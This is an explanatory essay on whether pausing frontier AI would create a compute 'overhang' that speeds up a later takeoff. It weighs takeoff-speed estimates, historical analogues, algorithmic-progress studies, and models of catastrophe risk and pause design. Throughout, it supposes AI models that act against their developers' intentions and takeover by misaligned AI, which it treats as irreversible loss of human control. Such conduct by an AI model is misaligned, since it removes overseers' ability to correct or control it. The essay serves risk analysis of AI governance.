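Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, also by Davidson, accepts that growing compute has safety benefits but warns that if the deal collapsed after years of compute accumulation, a takeoff could be much faster than one in 2030. Once AI can do AI research, extra compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at the same time, as Parrack (2026) also explains in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

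The calculation has two inputs, and both come from AI Futures Project. The first is the growth of the compute stock under Plan A: 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and between 0.1 and 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.7 means about fivefold growth. Forethought uses 0.2 for the later years:

- 2030 to the start of 2033: 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold
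- 2033 to 2040: 0.7 + (6 × 0.2) = 1.9 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold again

The other input is an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes takeoff about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, and a 10,000-fold increase is four:

- Deal collapses in 2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast
- Deal collapses in 2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast, which Forethought rounds to 600

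Forethought's example is a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal. The table shows how long it would last with the deal, and how that changes if a tenfold increase in compute only doubles the speed.

| Effect of ten times the compute | Deal collapses in 2033 | Deal collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff 5 times as fast | 25 times as fast: 15 days | 625 times as fast: 14 hours |
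| Takeoff 2 times as fast | 4 times as fast: 3 months | 16 times as fast: 23 days |

This assumption matters much more than the forecast of compute. Varying the growth rate after 2034 across the full range from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a speed-up in 2040 of about 240 to 1,600 times. Replacing the fivefold multiplier with a twofold one lowers the speed-up to 16 times. The calculation also assumes that the same multiplier holds through a 10,000-fold increase in compute, far beyond anything developers have experienced. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time however much compute is available, which makes the 14-hour figure especially doubtful.

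On the other hand, the figures cover only compute. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. Extra compute might also allow a takeoff that would have stalled without it. In that case, there would be no slower takeoff to compare it with.

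A shorter pause would have a much smaller effect. After a two-year pause, with six to nine times the compute, takeoff would be about four times as fast under the fivefold assumption and a little less than twice as fast under the twofold one. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about three months in the first case and six or seven months in the second.

### Why more projects could start a takeoff

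As compute grew, more companies and countries would also be able to attempt a fast takeoff. If the world's stock of compute grew 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, a company with 0.01% of it in 2040 would have as much as the whole world had in 2030. Better published algorithms would let still more of them try by reducing the compute required.

Plan A also deliberately spreads out compute. According to Forethought, the United States' share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and the rest of the world's from 12% to 45%. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the aim as letting several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities so that no one project gets an overwhelming lead. But this also means that more projects could break the agreement and have a real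 chance of winning.

Even if each project were very unlikely to break the deal, having more projects would make a breach more likely. For illustration, if each had an independent 1% chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be about 3% with three projects and 18% with twenty. In practice the risks wouldn't be independent. Forethought argues that a government that feared a rival's secret takeoff would be tempted to start its own first, because whoever reached superintelligence first might gain a decisive advantage.

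A faster takeoff makes that temptation stronger, because rivals have less time to notice and respond. If inspectors needed a week to confirm a breach, they would have 51 weeks left to act in a year-long takeoff but about one week in a 15-day takeoff. A 14-hour takeoff would be over days before they confirmed the breach. Under the twofold assumption, they would have about 16 days even in 2040, so the agreement's stability depends partly on whether that disputed assumption is right.

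To address this problem, AI Futures Project proposes that countries be able to destroy one another's new compute if the deal fails. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040, but only a 10% chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts without anyone detecting it.

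## What evidence is there that such a jump would happen?

Nobody has paused frontier AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Progress in other technologies has rarely jumped after an interruption, though few of those interruptions were much like an AI pause. The closest case within AI is OpenAI's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By one measure, the company's pretraining barely improved for almost three years and then improved very quickly in 2026. That looks a lot like a jump, but there are other explanations.

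### Jumps in other technologies

In late 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for older technologies that had jumped in the way the overhang objection predicts. He used two collections of data, which together contain several hundred graphs. One has 135 entries, most of which track the cost and production of a technology over time, and the other has 21 case studies, mostly of record performance.

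Heninger looked for technologies that had grown steadily, paused, and then grown quickly back to the old trend. He checked the history of each and counted a case only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a new law, had caused the pause, and the fast growth came from an important input that had kept improving during the pause. (For AI, that input would be chips.) He also looked for technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalized.

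His answer was "No." The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War diverted industry, and the record made no significant progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, and after 1958 private buyers could get them more easily. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record rose very quickly for two years. But it didn't quite get back to the prewar trend, and another pause followed.

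Other cases failed as examples for different reasons. The graph for optical cables has almost exactly the shape an overhang would produce, but the pause had a technical cause. The next generation needed three design changes at once, while earlier ones had mostly needed one. Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, might have produced an overhang. Manufacturing methods improved a great deal in those years, but Heninger found no usable prices from before and after. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

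A reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as another case. The Washington Naval Conference effectively stopped countries from building new battleship fleets, and the limits lapsed in 1936. In one dataset, the US fleet's tonnage then grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The reader added that aircraft had kept improving while the limits held, so the new aircraft carriers were far more useful than earlier ones would have been. Heninger concluded that something similar to an overhang might have happened in the US Navy, and perhaps in Italy's, but not in the other great powers' navies. The data were poor, in places wrong by about a factor of ten. The war also explains the growth more simply, since the United States would have built many ships to fight Japan with or without a treaty.

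Heninger's search is good evidence that full catch-up is uncommon. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an overhang needs both an outside interruption and an input that keeps improving, and few technologies have had both. The land speed record had both, and it partly caught up. Heninger's "No" may therefore reflect how rarely these conditions arise more than what happens when they do.

Heninger suggested reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or to leave stricter rules behind. Bans also drive away investors and talented people, who may not return. They can also reduce demand for the input, which can slow its improvement. Jet engines kept improving regardless of what happened to record-breaking cars, which were a tiny part of the market, but AI companies are among the main buyers of the chips they depend on.

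A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that AI may differ from many other technologies, where progress depends mostly on research into the technology itself and little builds up when that research stops. The reader argued that AI may depend more on compute, which will keep getting cheaper even during a pause. Compute probably will keep getting cheaper, but cheaper chips account for only a small part of the possible overhang. The installed base has grown mostly because companies have spent more on chips, and that spending could fall in a pause.

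### Would other bottlenecks slow the recovery?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, argues that a pause would hold back nearly everything AI progress needs. Companies would invest less in chip design and factories, produce fewer chips, and spend less on research and on tools for running large training jobs. Fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in a particular order. When the pause ended, developers would therefore face several shortages at once, and buying more chips would solve only one of them.

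A commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. It assumes that chips and algorithms each improve 64-fold and that developers are willing to spend eight times as much on their largest run. Together, these would make the first run after the pause effectively about 32,000 times as large as the last one before it.

Those assumptions are very generous. The 64-fold improvement requires three new generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last. If the stock of chips kept growing at its recent rate of 2.5 to 3 times a year, it would be 16 to 27 times larger after three years. Better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given result to about 1/23 over the same period. The combined factor is about 350 to 600. This is still an upper estimate because it assumes the pause slows neither chip production nor research.

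The two sides mainly disagree about demand for chips. The essay predicted that chipmakers would cut back if their largest customers stopped training bigger models. Commenters replied that people would keep using existing models, which also requires chips. Events since 2023 favor the commenters on this point. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, and rising chip rental prices in 2026 suggest that demand exceeded supply. If models stopped improving, demand might still grow for a year or two as more businesses adopted them, though perhaps more slowly, since part of today's investment is a bet on better models.

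The stock of AI chips could keep growing even if demand fell sharply. If a pause cut each year's chip sales to half of what they would otherwise have been, the stock would still roughly double in the first year at recent growth rates. By the end of the second year, it would be about four or five times its original size. Chips installed before the pause would remain however much investment fell. A hardware shortage is therefore unlikely to hold developers back after a short pause, unless the pause also stopped the supply of chips.

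Shortages of people and experience are more plausible. One commenter doubted that a pause would deter anyone from entering the field unless people expected it to last at least five years. But the engineers who stayed would get no practice with larger runs during the pause. Software that works on 100,000 chips can fail in new ways on a million, and they would have to find those failures afterward.

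How much the bottlenecks matter depends on what the pause stops. Another commenter accepted the essay's argument for a pause on all AI research, but guessed that a cap on only the largest training runs would leave 90% of the overhang problem. The 90% figure is only a guess, but such a cap would leave companies free to do most of their other work.

### How much compute does it take to find better algorithms?

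If researchers can find better algorithms with few chips, they would keep finding them during a training cap, and developers could apply all of those algorithms to large models when the cap ended. If the research needs large runs, fewer algorithms would build up during the cap.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute past discoveries needed. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of those nine still needed many chips for testing.

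Barnett then asked how many of these experiments would have fit under various limits:

| Limit on each researcher or developer | Share of the 36 innovations still possible |
|---|---|
| Total operations no greater than GPT-2's training run (2019) | About half |
| Hardware no faster than eight H100s | About half |

Both limits are extremely tight, since frontier developers now have more than a million H100e each. Barnett therefore concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median such innovation would need about 10^24 operations by 2028. A cap at that level could start to slow progress, though it would still be well below the size of frontier training runs.

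The estimates have errors in both directions. They leave out failed experiments, follow-up tests at larger scale, and everything companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. Barnett also covered only pretraining, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the opposite conclusion. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. At that scale, the improvements they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain. Including published estimates for other improvements still gave a total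 under a hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from algorithms that help more as training runs get larger. They trained models of several sizes with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extended these trends to the scale of 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

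The Transformer helps reconcile this with Barnett's work. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments in the original 2017 paper took about 4×10^19 operations on eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's, so researchers could have invented the Transformer under almost any cap on compute. But most of its value appeared only when developers used it at much larger scale, and they might not have recognized that value without large runs.

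This has two opposing implications for a pause. Researchers under a training cap would miss some good methods or underestimate them, so the backlog would be smaller. But the methods they did have could become more valuable as soon as more compute was available. A run ten times larger might then bring more than a tenfold gain compared with the older methods. Gundlach and colleagues emphasize the first effect and say that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

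The main weakness of their study is that it extrapolates a long way from small experiments. Their largest model had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a small error in the trend becomes a large one at the scale of 2023. They also ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026) did so in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, training combinations of model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold in six years, or nearly a doubling every year, without any increase in scale. Patel and Han's tests were relatively easy and the results somewhat noisy. Still, a training cap would mostly not restrict collecting and filtering data.

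Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also thinks scale matters less than the Transformer's history suggests. He accepts that some methods help more at larger scale. But he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs grow much less in a few months than in a decade. Most of the progress they measure would therefore have been possible without more compute. If he is right, a pause that held compute fixed would slow algorithmic progress only a little. The companies haven't published the data that would settle the question, and Davidson asks them to.

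### OpenAI's slow years in pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case some of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis of these figures written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the second rate, loss falls about as much in six months as it did in the three and a half years before February 2026.

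In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that the most likely explanation is an overhang. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up, and then used its accumulated compute in a few larger runs over the next five or six months. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is certain.

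If gw is right, this is the best evidence so far that a jump can happen in AI. One kind of progress nearly stopped while chips and ideas accumulated, and then most of the catching up took months. The episode would also count against the view that several bottlenecks must slow a recovery, at least for a company that has kept its staff and revenue.

But OpenAI wasn't paused, so it was free to attempt large runs, and it learned from them. One of them was GPT-4.5. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it was larger than the models around it and scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI's rivals also kept working, and it could learn from what they released. A worldwide pause would take away both advantages.

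OpenAI's models also kept improving. The company's o3 model, which was trained to reason before it answers, had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a score of 127 and o3 a score of 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The record therefore shows a jump in one part of training, but no standstill in capability followed by a jump.

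Another possible cause is that AI models now do some of the work of AI research, which could have sped up pretraining in 2026 even if OpenAI had never fallen behind. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test used only a small amount of text. One company's record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

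OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on progress. The size of any jump after such a limit ended would depend on how much capabilities had improved under it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with similar pretraining loss and found that their capabilities rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held at the frontier, a limit on pretraining would at most halve the speed of progress, and a full return to the old trend afterward would be a smaller jump. Ivanov isn't sure the result would carry over, especially if companies focused entirely on the kinds of training that remained legal.

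In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss record and discussed the drawbacks of using loss to set limits. In Lorica's summary, companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. This is an expectation rather than a measurement, but Kaplan helps run a frontier developer and knows what its researchers could do with the time.

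### What happens when a developer loses chips

Chinese developers may soon provide evidence from the opposite case, in which access to computing power is reduced. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts their use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), suppliers need a license if a data center gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. The Chinese company Moonshot had relied heavily on such chips to develop its Kimi K3 model.

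Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that a developer with good researchers can't easily replace lost chips with better ideas. Barnett could still be right that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of algorithms in rival countries, because testing an idea takes far less compute than training and releasing a flagship model.

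The estimate is a forecast about a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened. Chinese developers also have problems besides chips. American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Business Times reports that this is partly why Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If that's true, Z.ai, which is short of chips, could later apply the design to a much larger model.

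A slowdown at Moonshot would show that progress depends on compute, but that is only part of the case for a jump. Moonshot's recovery would be better evidence, if Washington lifted the restrictions after a year or two. A quick return to where the company would have been without them would support the catch-up model. If it went back to releasing a model every six months but stayed a year or more behind, that would support the old-rate model.

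## Would faster progress after a pause cancel the safety gained during it?

If progress does jump after a pause, the pause was a mistake on safety grounds only if the jump adds more danger than the pause removed. If two years of safety work cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and the jump raised it back to 13%, the pause would still have helped. Anyone making the overhang objection therefore has to show that a pause would increase total risk. Showing that takeoff would be faster isn't enough, partly because a faster takeoff is also shorter.

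### Two kinds of danger

State hazard is the danger per month of operating a model of a given capability. It adds up for as long as the model runs, because the model could act against its developers' intentions at any time. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger model whose behavior nobody knows yet. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

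If developers cross a range of capability in half the time, the total state hazard halves, because they spend half as many months with each model. The total step hazard doesn't change, because they still gain the same amount of capability. If these were the only effects, a faster takeoff would be safer, so the case against a jump has to depend on another effect, such as lost time for safety work.

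### What happens if a developer pauses and then catches up

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both hazards in an economic model of takeoff. Without a pause, takeoff lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. (By the same rule, ten times the compute speeds research up about 3.2 times, between the twofold and fivefold assumptions in the "dry tinder" calculation.) Stronger models also speed up the research that produces their successors.

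In this scenario, the probability of catastrophe without a pause is 75%, where catastrophe means humans irreversibly losing control of AI. That figure is a judgment from a worked example by AI Futures Project, and many people would put it much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%.

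The model adds up hazard over time, and a total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to a total of 1.386. Half of the total is state hazard and half is step hazard. Both are concentrated near the end of takeoff, with three quarters of the total in the last three months.

This example assumes that safety research achieves nothing, to isolate the effect of the jump. A developer pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff while its compute grows fourfold. When it resumes, it progresses twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. This speedup shrinks to about 1.35 times by the end of takeoff, because the developer's compute would also have grown during takeoff without the pause. Takeoff then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays its end by only about five months.

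The change in total hazard is the exposure while waiting minus the exposure saved after resuming:

ΔH = δ × h(Fₚ) − ∫ h(F) × t₀′(F) × s(F) dF

Here δ is the length of the pause in months, h(F) is the monthly state hazard at capability F, and Fₚ is the level at which the developer pauses. The integral covers every level from Fₚ to the end of takeoff. At each level, t₀′(F) is the time per unit of capability without a pause, and s(F) is the share of that time the developer saves by having more compute. In this example, s(F) falls from a half to about a quarter. The formula omits step hazard because it is the same on both paths.

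The paused model is weak, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so 12 months of waiting add 0.028 to the total hazard. Crossing the later, more dangerous levels faster subtracts 0.201. Total hazard falls by 0.173, to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%. The pause lowers the risk even if the safety research is useless, because the developer spends more time with a weak model and less with dangerous ones.

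A pause that starts at month 12.8 leaves the risk unchanged, and a later one increases the risk because it keeps a dangerous model in operation for longer. Starting at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. If takeoff would normally last 36 months, the benefit of pausing at the start falls to 2.3 points, and the break-even date moves to month 30.

The result also depends on state hazard rising steeply with capability. If every model were equally dangerous to operate, a pause would raise the risk because it would lengthen the total time. For a similar reason, a steady slowdown under a compute-share rule adds 5.4 points to the risk when safety research achieves nothing.

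### When a jump makes things worse

Gan assumes that the monthly danger from training stronger models is proportional to speed. If developers move twice as fast, that danger doubles but lasts half as long, so the total stays the same. If doubling the speed more than doubled the monthly danger, gaining each unit of capability would be more dangerous at higher speed. A jump would then add step hazard, possibly more than the state hazard it avoids.

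Gan doesn't calculate the break-even point, but the model's curves allow a rough estimate. A 12-month pause at the start would break even if doubling the speed roughly tripled the monthly danger from advancing. The table compares Gan's assumption with one in which doubling the speed quadruples that danger. Only the 70% figure is Gan's own result. The other pause figures extend the same scenario, in which safety research achieves nothing.

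| Pause at the start of takeoff | Catastrophe if doubling speed doubles the danger | Catastrophe if doubling speed quadruples the danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 70% | 78% |
| 24 months | 65% | 85% |

A longer pause makes the disagreement larger, because a developer can't reduce the state hazard below zero, while the added step hazard has no limit. The figures may exaggerate the jump for a pause today, since they assume that compute grows fourfold a year, while the world's stock has recently grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year.

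There are good reasons to think danger could rise more than proportionally. Developers would have less time to test each model before building the next, and might miss a warning sign they would otherwise have caught. AI Impacts argues that smoother progress would help governments, auditors and standards bodies prepare for powerful AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly worries that a pause would leave the world no chance to adapt to the weaker systems that would otherwise have come in between.

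On the other hand, governments and auditors could use the extra time to prepare, though they would have to work from the models that already existed. Nobody has measured how danger varies with the speed of progress, so it isn't clear which of the table's two columns is more accurate. The difference matters much more for a pause of several years with compute growing throughout than for a short pause, which changes the risk only modestly in either case.

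### How much safety the pause buys

The analysis so far makes the harsh assumption that safety research achieves nothing. Gan also tries a more hopeful assumption, again from AI Futures Project, which judged that capping each company's risk and having outside assessors check it could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as equivalent to a 12-month pause with no growth in compute. On that assumption, a month of ordinary safety research, using 5% of a developer's compute, removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

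The table gives results for several 12-month pauses. In every row except the last, the developer resumes full-speed research afterward and benefits from the extra compute.

| 12-month pause | Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | As fitted | 75% |
| Starts at month 0 | None | 70% |
| Starts at month 15 | None | 83% |
| Starts at month 10; research chips serve customers | As fitted | 63% |
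| Starts early; research chips do safety work | A quarter of the fitted value | 54% |
| Starts at month 1.5; research chips do safety work | As fitted | 20% |
| Starts at month 0; research chips do safety work; old pace afterward | As fitted | 15% |

The last two rows come closest to answering this section's question. The pause leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe with a jump and 15% without one. The pauses start six weeks apart, so the comparison isn't exact, but the jump seems to undo only about five points of a 60-point gain. The jump raises the risk in this model because safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a faster takeoff leaves fewer months for it.

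How the chips are used during the pause matters far more. If all of them serve customers, as in a strict research halt, the developer still learns something from studying its existing models, but the gain is only 12 points instead of 55.

On these figures, a jump in the speed of progress would cancel the whole benefit of an early pause only if safety research achieved very little or danger rose much faster than speed. The figures don't establish that a real pause would work so well. The 40% and the 75% are both judgments, and treating the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause is a further assumption. The model also leaves out rivals who might overtake the developer.

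### Is a month worth more early or late?

A pause can come too early, because safety work on today's models helps only to the extent that it applies to later ones. A long pause before 2017, for instance, might have produced detailed safety research on designs that developers soon abandoned for the Transformer.

AI Impacts expects time to be most valuable near dangerous levels of capability, because researchers would then have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what they needed to make safe. A jump in capabilities is worst at that point because it leaves developers with less of that time.

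Bostrom makes a similar argument using a model with several phases. Before AI with general human-level abilities exists, safety researchers have to work on its predecessors. Once developers have built it, researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects safety research to then progress very fast for weeks to months, and fast for about another year, before returns diminish. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

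This seems to conflict with Gan's finding that late pauses are dangerous, partly because Gan and Bostrom assume different things about what happens to the model. In Gan's scenario, the current model keeps running during the pause, and near the end of takeoff it is already very dangerous. Bostrom has in mind a system that developers study under constraints and haven't yet deployed widely. A late pause is much more attractive if developers can keep the model contained.

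Gan also tests how far the best date moves when early safety work loses value. In these tests, the developer switches its research chips to safety work for 12 months and then resumes at its old pace.

| Safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
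| 3 times as productive | All | Month 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| As productive as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44 points | 44 points |
| 3 times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | 45 points | 48 points |

Losing half the knowledge lowers the result by about 16 points, and choosing the best date recovers at most three of them. Waiting for better models leaves the developer with less protection as it passes through the earlier levels. However, Gan starts counting time only when AI can fully automate software engineering. These tests don't cover a pause long before then, which could lose more than half of what researchers learned.

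### If the risk is already very low or very high

A pause can't remove much risk if there is little to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe without a pause were 10% instead of 75%, and all of Gan's hazards shrank in proportion, the early pause with useless safety research would lower it to about 8.8%. A reduction of about one percentage point might not justify a year's delay, especially for people who think the jump has dangers the model leaves out.

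Bostrom works out how long it would be worth waiting from the point of view of people alive today. In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left, while safe superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 years by ending aging. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

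where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work halves the risk every year, r is 0.69 and the threshold is about 3.4%. Someone who starts with a risk of 1% should then launch at once. The best wait is about seven months for a starting risk of 5%, two and a half years for 20%, and nearly four years for 50%.

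Binder was also surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But these results depend on whose interests count. Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves out future generations, and counting them could justify much longer delays. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

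The jump also matters less to people who think catastrophe is nearly certain, because a faster takeoff can't reduce the chance of survival much further. In one version of Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe without a pause is 99.6%. The early pause then lowers it by only about half a point, and the pause at month 15, which added 7.7 points before, adds only 0.3. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, want a treaty of unlimited duration. On their view, a pause mainly needs to last long enough for people to solve the problem.

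The overhang objection is therefore strongest for people who think an ordinary takeoff might well go wrong but has a good chance of going right.

### Would a pause collapse, or never end?

A jump in progress requires the pause to end, and people disagree about how likely that is. One *AI 2040* team member gave the US–China deal a 50% chance of failing by 2040, which works out to about 7% a year, or 13% over two years, if the risk is the same every year. A longer pause is therefore more likely to collapse at some point, and it also leaves more compute available when it does.

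Even so, a colleague who accepts the 50% figure prefers a crude slowdown to none. He puts the chance of a very good future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with ten years of simple compute caps, and 95% with a well-managed version of the deal. He also warns that accumulated compute could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. These are personal guesses from someone who helped design the deal.

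The opposite worry is that the pause would never end. In 2023 one critic estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would restrict advanced AI for more than a decade, with no fixed end date. Past moratoriums have had both outcomes. Scientists soon ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. But Germany's three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear plants in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out.

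Bostrom describes how a short pause could drag on because decision-makers might prefer to wait a little longer each time the date for resuming arrived. They are also rarely very old or very sick, so they would usually have less to lose from a delay than the people who most need new medicine. Competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant developer or an international body might face little competition.

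An overhang could keep a pause in place. If officials saw that ending the pause would cause a jump in AI capabilities, they would have a reason to extend it, and the jump would get bigger as more chips arrived. Some supporters of a pause reply that a real one would also stop chips and algorithms from improving, and would end only when there was broad agreement that it was safe to resume development. That would remove most of the overhang, but it would also make the pause harder to end.

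The leading developer could avoid much of this by pausing alone and using up its own lead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. He puts current leads at a few months, so little compute would build up during the pause, but there would also be little time for safety work.

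## Can a pause be designed so that unused compute does not build up?

The only sure way to keep compute from building up during a pause is to stop the supply of new chips. Other designs let the stock grow and try to control how developers use it. Governments could keep the chips busy serving customers, limit how fast developers start using the extra compute after the pause, or have companies build new data centers where a rival country could disable them. The table compares the results of a two-year pause, assuming that the stock would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 each year.

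| Design | Compute in place after two years | What restrains developers when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips busy | 6 to 9 times the starting level | Obligations to customers |
| Stop the supply | About 1.25 times | A shortage of chips |
| Release slowly | 6 to 9 times | A legal cap that rises each year |
| Make new compute removable | 6 to 9 times, or about the starting level if a rival disables the additions | The rival's threat |

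The small increase under a supply halt comes from chips that companies had bought but not installed as of the end of 2025.

### Keeping the chips busy

AI Futures Project sees its 100% inference floor as a stopgap. Its longer-term rule is the compute-share limit described earlier, with 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for capabilities.

The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it to advance capabilities. Companies would publish their results and nearly all their code, except for things like code that reveals a model's design. Stricter publication rules would make cheating less worthwhile, but companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the research less relevant to their real models. The group would adjust the rules until they produced safety work without much progress in capabilities,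 and only then raise the share to 25%.

Chips that serve customers are still part of the overhang, because their owners can quickly move them back to research. Suppose a developer used half its compute for research before a two-year research halt, and its total compute grew six- to ninefold during the halt. Returning to the old split afterward would give it six to nine times as much research compute as before, and dropping its customers altogether would give it 12 to 18 times as much. Contracts and lost revenue would discourage dropping customers, but perhaps not if the developer thought a rival was about to pull ahead.

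An inference floor could produce a larger overhang than a full shutdown, because paying customers give companies the money and a reason to buy more chips.

A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as total compute grows. Cutting capabilities research from 50% of compute to 5% is initially a tenfold reduction. But if total compute grows 2.5 to 3 times a year, that 5% will equal the original amount of research compute after two to two and a half years. AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. On that assumption, the initial cut is fivefold, and growth would offset it in about a year and a half. To hold capabilities research at its reduced level while total compute tripled each year, regulators would have to lower its share from 5% to 1.7% after one year and 0.6% after two.

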